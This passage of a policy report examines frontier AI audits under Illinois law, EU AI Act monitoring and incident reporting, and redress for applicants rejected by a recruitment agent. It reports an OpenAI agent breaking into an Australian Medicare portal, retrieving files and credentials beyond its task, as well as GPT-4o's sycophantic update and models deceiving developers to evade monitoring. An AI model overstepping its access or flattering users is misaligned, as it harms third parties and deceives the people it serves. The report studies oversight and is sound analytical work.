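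The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to justify a disputed conclusion, and next year's auditor won't be able to check the same evidence.

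Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result. Unlike the DSA, the Act has no explicit waiting period for auditors who have also worked as consultants, and no limit on how many years a firm can audit the same company. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count.

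Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. It must also send the state the redacted copy, but not the full report, so the officials who enforce the law may know less than the auditor.

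A developer that fails to arrange an audit or doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly specifies that only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of worldwide turnover, or $30 million for the same company.

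The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### Related laws and the EU code

Several other measures deal with outside checks on AI developers, but none of them requires a yearly compliance audit.

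| Measure | Status | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None required |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | Standards and a public register for auditors |
| Virginia's HB 797 | Study under way | Possible licences for auditors |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025; voluntary | Outside tests of models, with exceptions |

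SB 53 and the RAISE Act resemble the Illinois law in most other respects, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue. All three require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that under this requirement companies describe their own commitments and are not obliged to have an audit. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53 as vague on accountability, partly because it does not require an audit.

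California has since passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register with rules on auditors' independence, transparency and integrity (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Working groups will draw up the standards and procedures, and anyone offering an AI audit must register, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. These laws could improve audits, but developers can still choose not to be audited.

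In Virginia, a legislative commission is studying whether the state should license auditors, and lawmakers may consider a bill early in 2027.

The EU's code helps developers comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies that sign the chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test these models for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed such an assessment. They can also skip it if they can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

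The code and the Illinois law therefore call for different work from outsiders. An evaluator under the code might try to get a model to help with a biological weapon, while an auditor in Illinois might only check that the developer ran the tests its framework promised. Ideally a developer would have both, because good tests are of little use if the company ignores the results, and a company can run every test it promised even if those tests are too easy.

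### Checking a plan that the company wrote

The Illinois law requires the framework to cover ten subjects but doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. A developer with a vague plan may therefore do better in an audit than one with a strict plan.

Since the law penalises developers for breaking their own promises, their lawyers have a reason to advise them to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons before letting its own staff use it, and another promises to do so "where appropriate". Each finishes 12 models in a year, of which the first developer tests 11 and the second tests three. The auditor would have to decide whether the first developer's missing test was a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty for it. The second developer could pass its audit despite testing far fewer models.

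The auditor's recommendations may not correct this, because the Act requires only advice on how the developer can better ensure compliance. An auditor who thought the second company's plan was dangerously weak would not have to say so.

Publication provides some protection. Customers and researchers can read both frameworks and notice which is weaker. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop a promise it has broken. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, defends the general approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to prescribe the right precautions now and that companies have much of the technical expertise. Such laws let companies design their own practices while producing evidence for later, more specific rules. The report also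 says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The state has no required audits to supply that evidence.

### Everyday harm

Under the Illinois law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given someone expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

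Most harm caused by chatbots falls outside this definition. If a chatbot gave 60 people dangerous advice about medicines in separate conversations and all 60 became seriously ill, their illnesses would probably not count as a single incident, and none of the three kinds of conduct would apply. The definition also would not cover the 150 applicants a year whom the recruitment agent misread before its provider took further measures.

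The narrow scope lets an auditor examine a few extreme dangers more thoroughly than they could examine every possible harm. But the public may not notice the limits. A headline that a developer had "passed its safety audit" could easily reassure parents about a chatbot that no auditor had tested with children. The DSA covers more of these everyday harms, including those to children and mental health, but only for services with enough users in the EU.

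### Who could do the audits?

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but there is no established equivalent for the safety of frontier models. CDT adds that experts disagree about which AI risks matter most and how they might arise.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. The Act requires auditors to have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and to be financially independent of the developer. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first. The firm advises developers to start looking now and suggests that companies experienced in cybersecurity audits could acquire the necessary expertise by 2028.

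The EU's code lets a developer go ahead without an outside evaluation if it searches properly and finds no evaluator. The Illinois law has no such exception, so if auditors are scarce, a developer might hire a weak one just to avoid a penalty. The attorney general would have few settled standards for objecting.

A yearly audit may also be too slow for companies that release several models a year. The embedded evaluators that GovAI recommends could follow a company's decisions as staff make them. In 2026, an outside review with deep access found gaps in a leading developer's monitoring of its own AI agents. A compliance auditor who read only policies and approvals could easily have missed those gaps. The Illinois law would allow an auditor to work on the developer's premises but would not require continuous access. An evaluator who spends all year with the same colleagues may find it harder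 to criticise them, so embedding makes the rules on independence more important.

### The arguments over required audits

Supporters often compare these audits with financial ones. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, points out that accounting firms risk their reputations when they approve accounts. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example also shows that this risk does not always prevent bad audits. An AI auditor's mistake may also be harder to discover, because a dangerous model might cause no visible harm for years.

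A better argument for audits is that without outside verification, authorities learn mostly what companies choose to tell them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without such verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. It cites a report commissioned by California that used the tobacco industry to show how companies can mislead the public even when evidence is available. Zornetta's findings support this argument, since auditors found discrepancies in reports that platforms were legally required to publish.

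One objection is that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and Levi and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. The objection is less persuasive than it was. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois, California and New York laws share the same basic structure, so a developer that already complies in California and New York would mainly have to add the audit.

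Illinois also lets developers comply instead with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, if the state designates one. The federal standard would have to require independent audits, among other things. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary government review of new models. Newsom, who signed California's laws, has called for national rules as well.

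Sceptics can also point to the DSA's first audits, in which even large, experienced audit firms mostly checked paperwork when they assessed systemic risks. Illinois's auditors will have fewer established methods and may face tighter limits on what they can copy. These problems justify low expectations for the first reports, but they are a weaker argument for delaying the audits, because auditors are unlikely to develop better methods without companies to audit.

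### What the recruitment agent's provider can rely on

Suppose the developer of the recruitment agent's language model publishes its first Illinois audit report in late 2028, and the auditor finds that the developer "substantially complied". The agent's provider can use the report to answer some questions about the model, but it needs its own evidence for most of them.

| The provider's question | What the developer's audit adds | What the provider still needs |
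|---|---|---|
| Does the developer protect the model against tampering? | Some evidence, if the weights are unreleased and the report isn't too heavily redacted | A contract that requires prompt notice of security breaches |
| Which languages does the model support? | A check that the developer published a list | Tests with applicants who write in a second language |
| Does the agent score those applicants fairly? | Nothing | Paired tests and a review of real transcripts |
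| Will the agent obey instructions hidden in a CV? | Probably nothing | Its own attack tests, with the agent's tools switched on |
| Has the model changed since the last test? | Little, because small changes need no transparency report | Notice of every change, and version numbers in the log |
| Can anyone reconstruct a disputed rejection? | Nothing | Its own logs and access to the developer's records |

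The audit would not relieve the provider of any duty under the AI Act. A salesperson who relied on the developer's report to tell the employer that the agent was "independently audited" would be misleading the employer, because the auditor never examined the agent.

An audit of ChatGPT under the DSA would add even less. It concerns a service OpenAI offers to the public, so it would not cover the recruitment agent even if both used the same model.

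An unfavourable report could be more useful to the provider than a favourable one. If the auditor found that the developer had released substantially modified models without publishing the required transparency reports, the provider would know that its agent's scores might change without warning. It could then repeat its paired test every week, instead of only after changes it knows about, and ask the developer to keep the current version available until the provider has finished testing the next one.

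## Monitoring a deployed agent, reporting incidents and giving redress

A yearly audit may come months after a fault begins. The AI Act therefore requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems after release and act on what they find.

### Duties after release

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as its system is in use, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider has to write a monitoring plan before release and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission is preparing guidelines on monitoring, and until they appear each provider has to design its own plan.

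The provider of the recruitment agent doesn't have all the information it needs, because the employer receives the complaints and knows whom it hired. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the employer, as deployer, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. If the employer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority without undue delay. An instruction only to "monitor performance" would give the employer little guidance, so the provider should list what to count and where to send the figures.

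CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management divides the work after release into collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it, which often means changing the risk register. Suppose that after ten weeks, reviewers have read 500 transcripts and found four job conditions that the agent invented. The estimate in the register was one in 1,000 interviews. At the observed rate, the agent would invent 160 conditions a year, and if a quarter of the affected applicants withdraw, the employer would lose 40 applicants a year. That is 1 in 500, twice the provider's limit. The provider accepted this risk before release, and it now has to correct the estimate and find out why its precautions aren't working.

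For some products, monitoring can affect whether the provider may sell them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Those safeguards include correcting misuse that the provider observes or others report.

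### A monitoring plan for the recruitment agent

The agent conducts about 385 interviews a week, about 58 of them with applicants who write in a second language. A plan might look like this.

| What to check | How often | Alarm level | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who scored above the cut-off but received a rejection | Every night, in all the logs | One | Pause the email tool |
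| Scores for 100 fixed test applications | Every night | Three applications cross the cut-off in either direction | Hold new scores and ask the model's developer what changed |
| Gap in pass rates between second-language and other applicants | Weekly, using the last eight weeks | Five percentage points wider than in the tests | Recruiters read second-language applications below the cut-off |
| Faults in 50 transcripts chosen at random | Weekly | Three | Read another 200 |
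| Complaints and requests for human review | Weekly | Two about the same problem | Search the logs for other applicants with the problem |

The pass-rate comparison covers eight weeks because one week has too few applicants. With 58 people in the smaller group, chance alone would commonly move the gap between the two groups' pass rates by about seven points.

The nightly checks cover every record, but they find only faults that somebody anticipated. Human reviewers can notice new ones, such as a question about an applicant's plans to have children. They should score some transcripts before seeing the agent's score, or they may simply agree with it.

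At least one person on duty at the employer should be able to pause the agent without a manager's approval or the provider's help. A pause should stop new interviews, hold unsent emails and preserve the logs, and a recruiter should contact anyone whose interview it interrupted. The provider also needs a way to pause the agent for all customers, since they share software. Restarting the agent should require more people than pausing it. Recruiters with vacancies to fill will want it back quickly, so someone outside the hiring team should first confirm that the fault is gone.

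### How a rise in failures goes unnoticed

Suppose that in 1% of interviews the agent makes a mistake that a careful reader would recognise, and a change raises this to 3%. The number of applicants with a faulty interview rises from about 4 to 12 a week. Reviewers read 50 random transcripts a week and raise the alarm if they find three faults.

Chance of an alarm in one week = 1 − chance of finding 0, 1 or 2 faults

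Average wait in weeks = 1 ÷ chance of an alarm in one week

At the new rate, the chance of an alarm is 19% a week, so the average wait is 5.3 weeks. By then the change has harmed about 40 applicants. Reading more transcripts shortens the wait, as the table shows. The alarm levels in the table keep the chance of a false alarm below 2% a week when the rate hasn't changed.

| Transcripts read each week | Faults that trigger the alarm | Chance of an alarm each week after the rise | Average wait | Chance of no alarm in four weeks |
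|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 19% | 5.3 weeks | 43% |
| 100 | 4 | 35% | 2.8 weeks | 18% |
| 200 | 6 | 56% | 1.8 weeks | 4% |

A smaller rise can do more harm before anyone notices it. If the rate went from 1% to 1.5%, the average wait for an alarm with 50 transcripts would be almost six months, and the change would have harmed about 50 applicants by then. Reviewers' mistakes also lengthen the wait, to almost 13 weeks on average if they overlook one fault in three after the rise to 3%.

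The employer could lower the alarm level from three faults to two, which would cut the average wait from 5.3 weeks to 2.2 but cause a false alarm about every 11 weeks. This seems worthwhile for a hiring tool, because a false alarm adds a few days of reading, whereas people lose out on jobs when an alarm is missed.

### When the agent changes

Many increases in failures follow a change to the agent. Under the AI Act, a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Other changes don't require a new conformity assessment, but they still need testing.

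| Change to the recruitment agent | Tests before release | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the language model | All fairness tests, attack tests and complete interviews | Probably, if the provider had not planned for it and scores move enough to affect accuracy or fairness |
| A developer corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt | The automatic paired test | Normally not |
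| A developer tells the agent to reward "concise, professional answers" | Tests for each group of applicants | Possibly, because different people may now pass |
| The provider adds a tool that reads applicants' social media profiles | A new risk analysis, then attack tests and complete interviews | Probably, because the tool brings in new data and new risks |

A provider can plan for some of these changes in the original assessment. For example, the assessment could state that a new model version may replace the old one if no group's pass rate on a fixed test set moves by more than two percentage points. The Act's exception for systems that keep learning doesn't clearly cover such a switch, but its definition of substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned. Until the Commission publishes its guidelines on modification, the provider can reasonably argue that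 the switch falls outside the definition.

The supplier may also update the model without telling anyone, which is why the monitoring plan includes scoring the same 100 applications every night. When the provider knows about a change, it can release the new version to a tenth of applicants first. This limits the damage but is a weak test, because 38 interviews a week would contain only about one fault even at a 3% failure rate. Before this release, the provider should run both versions on the same stored interviews, and it should keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

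### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's release checks failed to stop an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The company released the update on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users soon noticed that the model praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced people's anger and doubts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

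In an account published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new signal had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

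OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the numerical test results are good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, build sycophancy into its release tests, let some users try updates early and announce even subtle changes. The promises were voluntary, and no outsider was required to check whether OpenAI kept them.

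ChatGPT's users found the fault within days because there were so many of them and they could compare the new version with the old. Applicants usually use the recruitment agent only once, so they can't make that comparison. If the provider relied on applicants' satisfaction ratings, an agent that complimented everyone could score very well while misreading their answers.

### Which incidents must companies report?

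Monitoring sometimes reveals harm that a company has to report. The table compares four laws. The European law applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the American laws apply to frontier developers.

| Law | What counts | Usual deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
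| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Closely follows California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |

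Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out the four kinds of critical safety incident in the Illinois law:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

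California and Illinois also set a 24-hour deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Law firms disagree about what the Illinois deadline covers. Morrison Foerster describes a separate notice to the police or a public safety body, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) treats it as a shorter deadline for the ordinary report. A developer in doubt can send both the notice and the ordinary report within 24 hours.

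The European definition is much broader. Suppose monitoring shows that the recruitment agent scored 140 second-language applicants too low. None of the three American laws would cover this. But if it was indirect discrimination on ethnic grounds, it breached EU equality law and could be a serious incident under the European definition, even though nobody was injured.

The definition of a serious incident sets no minimum number of victims for breaches of fundamental rights. Under a literal reading, a single discriminatory rejection might count, and authorities could receive more reports than they can use. If providers report only large-scale discrimination, they have to set the threshold themselves. The Commission has promised guidance on serious incidents.

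The provider may send an incomplete first report and add to it later. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect an investigation of the causes. This can conflict with the need to fix a fault immediately. A provider can meet both needs by pausing the agent, saving an exact copy of the faulty version and sending the report before it installs the correction.

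### Harm that builds up slowly

A reporting deadline starts from an event, and psychological harm from a chatbot may not have one. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every night. Over five months he stops seeing his friends, sleeps badly and becomes convinced that only the chatbot understands him. No single message looks like an incident. His family may not know about the conversations, and the company can't easily tell whether the chatbot made him lonelier or he used it more because he was already getting worse.

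Even if he became seriously ill, most of the laws in the table would not apply. Companionship is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, and the American definitions require bodily injury, catastrophic risk or deception of the developer. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's voluntary code for these developers mentions mental health, but someone has to establish a probable causal link.

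Laws on companion chatbots mostly require standing precautions instead. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report their number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users of all ages that they are not talking to a human.

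The main advantage of these rules is that they don't depend on anyone proving what caused an illness. But the crisis procedure would not help the man in the example if he never mentioned suicide, and he could dismiss a reminder in a second. The yearly count of referrals is also hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the chatbot has got better at recognising it. An operator could learn more by tracking how users' time on the service and signs of isolation change over months, but it would have to analyse very private conversations.

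### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Incident rules also leave out some cases that are sudden and well documented. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without some of the company's usual safeguards. It did not plan to release the model. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

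When the agent couldn't find the figure, it got into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read anyone's medical records. The company also identified activity involving three other government sites, though some of that material was already public.

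Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of earlier runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
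| 11 September | Agency staff find the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Its first email also said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement, as Gibson reports it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. First reports often contain such errors, which is a good reason to require follow-up reports. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It has since restricted its models' network access and expanded its monitoring.

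None of the four laws in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to report the breach. The AI Act's rule covers high-risk systems on the EU market, and this was an internal model acting in Australia. California's SB 53 was in force and applies to developers of OpenAI's size, but the breach injured nobody, was not a catastrophe under the law's definition, and apparently involved no deception of OpenAI. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, and the result would probably have been the same under them because their definitions are similar.

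If the definitions had covered the incident, however, and OpenAI first knew of it on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have ended on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August, both well before the email of 10 September. The reports would still have gone to American state agencies, with no duty to tell the Australian government. Better monitoring would have mattered more than a reporting deadline, because a deadline starts only once a company notices an incident, and the delay before OpenAI noticed this one was longer than the delay afterwards.

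### What Australia proposes

The Australian government commissioned a review of the case. In the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet judges the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including "misaligned behaviour" and cyber incidents involving agents. Such a rule would cover the Medicare breach whether or not it injured anyone.

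The review also criticises the government, whose procedures for cyber incidents work well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an agent that broke in while looking up a statistic. Uncertainty about whether the case was new delayed discussion of its wider importance. A report filed within a 72-hour deadline could still achieve little if it sat in a general inbox, so a reporting law also needs a staffed contact point. The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 raises a similar issue in California, which must decide how to sort the incident reports it receives.

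The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans to legislate in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching security duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to notify the government quickly. The government is also considering a criminal offence that would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. How well the offence deters companies would depend heavily on what courts consider reasonable for behaviour that developers find hard to predict.

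Severe penalties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents or admitting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review suggests protecting developers who report incidents and near misses, much as Australia already limits how agencies may use some information about cyber attacks. That seems sensible for early warnings, as long as a company can't use a report to escape responsibility for the harm.

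### Redress for applicants

Reports to an authority don't give a rejected applicant her interview back. In the EU, she has several other options.

| What she can do | Where she goes | What she can get |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | The employer | The agent's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
| Ask for human review (data protection law) | The employer | A person who reconsiders the decision and hears her side |
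| Complain about a breach of the AI Act (Article 85) | The market surveillance authority | Possibly an investigation, but no right to compensation |
| Claim discrimination | An equality body or a court | Advice or, from a court, compensation |

Article 86 gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. An answer like "We used AI to support our assessment" would hardly meet this standard. A useful explanation might be that the agent scored her 55 against a cut-off of 60, that it marked her down for short answers, and that no recruiter read her application. She could then reply that she writes short answers because English is her second language. This right, like the other high-risk rules, will matter in practice from December 2027.

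The existing right to human review covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an employer might argue that it doesn't apply because recruiters make the decisions. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The recruitment agent's score probably qualifies, since recruiters seldom look at candidates below the cut-off.

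A review is worth little if the reviewer just confirms the score. The recruiter should read the transcript before seeing the score and have the authority to offer an interview while the job is still open. If 400 people a year ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the employer will spend about 133 hours a year on them, which is manageable for 20,000 interviews.

Few of the people harmed by a fault complain, and those who do are also unusual. When a review shows that the agent misread one applicant's language, the employer should find other applicants with similar answers and offer them a review without waiting for them to ask. It should also send the results to the provider, because an overturned rejection is evidence about the risk.

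### Protection for whistle-blowers

Staff may know about a fault that no applicant could discover. The EU's whistle-blower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects workers who report a breach to their employer or directly to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. A company that dismisses someone who made a report must prove that the dismissal had another cause. The AI Office also runs an online channel that accepts anonymous reports.

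The Illinois law protects employees of frontier developers who disclose a violation of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster reads this as covering only employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents, while Crowell & Moring also mentions contractors. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously within the company and must update them monthly on its response. They must also report to their directors every quarter, excluding any director implicated in a complaint.

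The recruitment agent's provider has 200 staff, so the European directive requires it to have an internal reporting channel. A manager there might raise the alarm level from three faults a week to six, without changing the sample, to avoid having to investigate before a big sale. An engineer could work out from this section's table that the alarm would now almost never sound, and could take the old and new settings to the authority.
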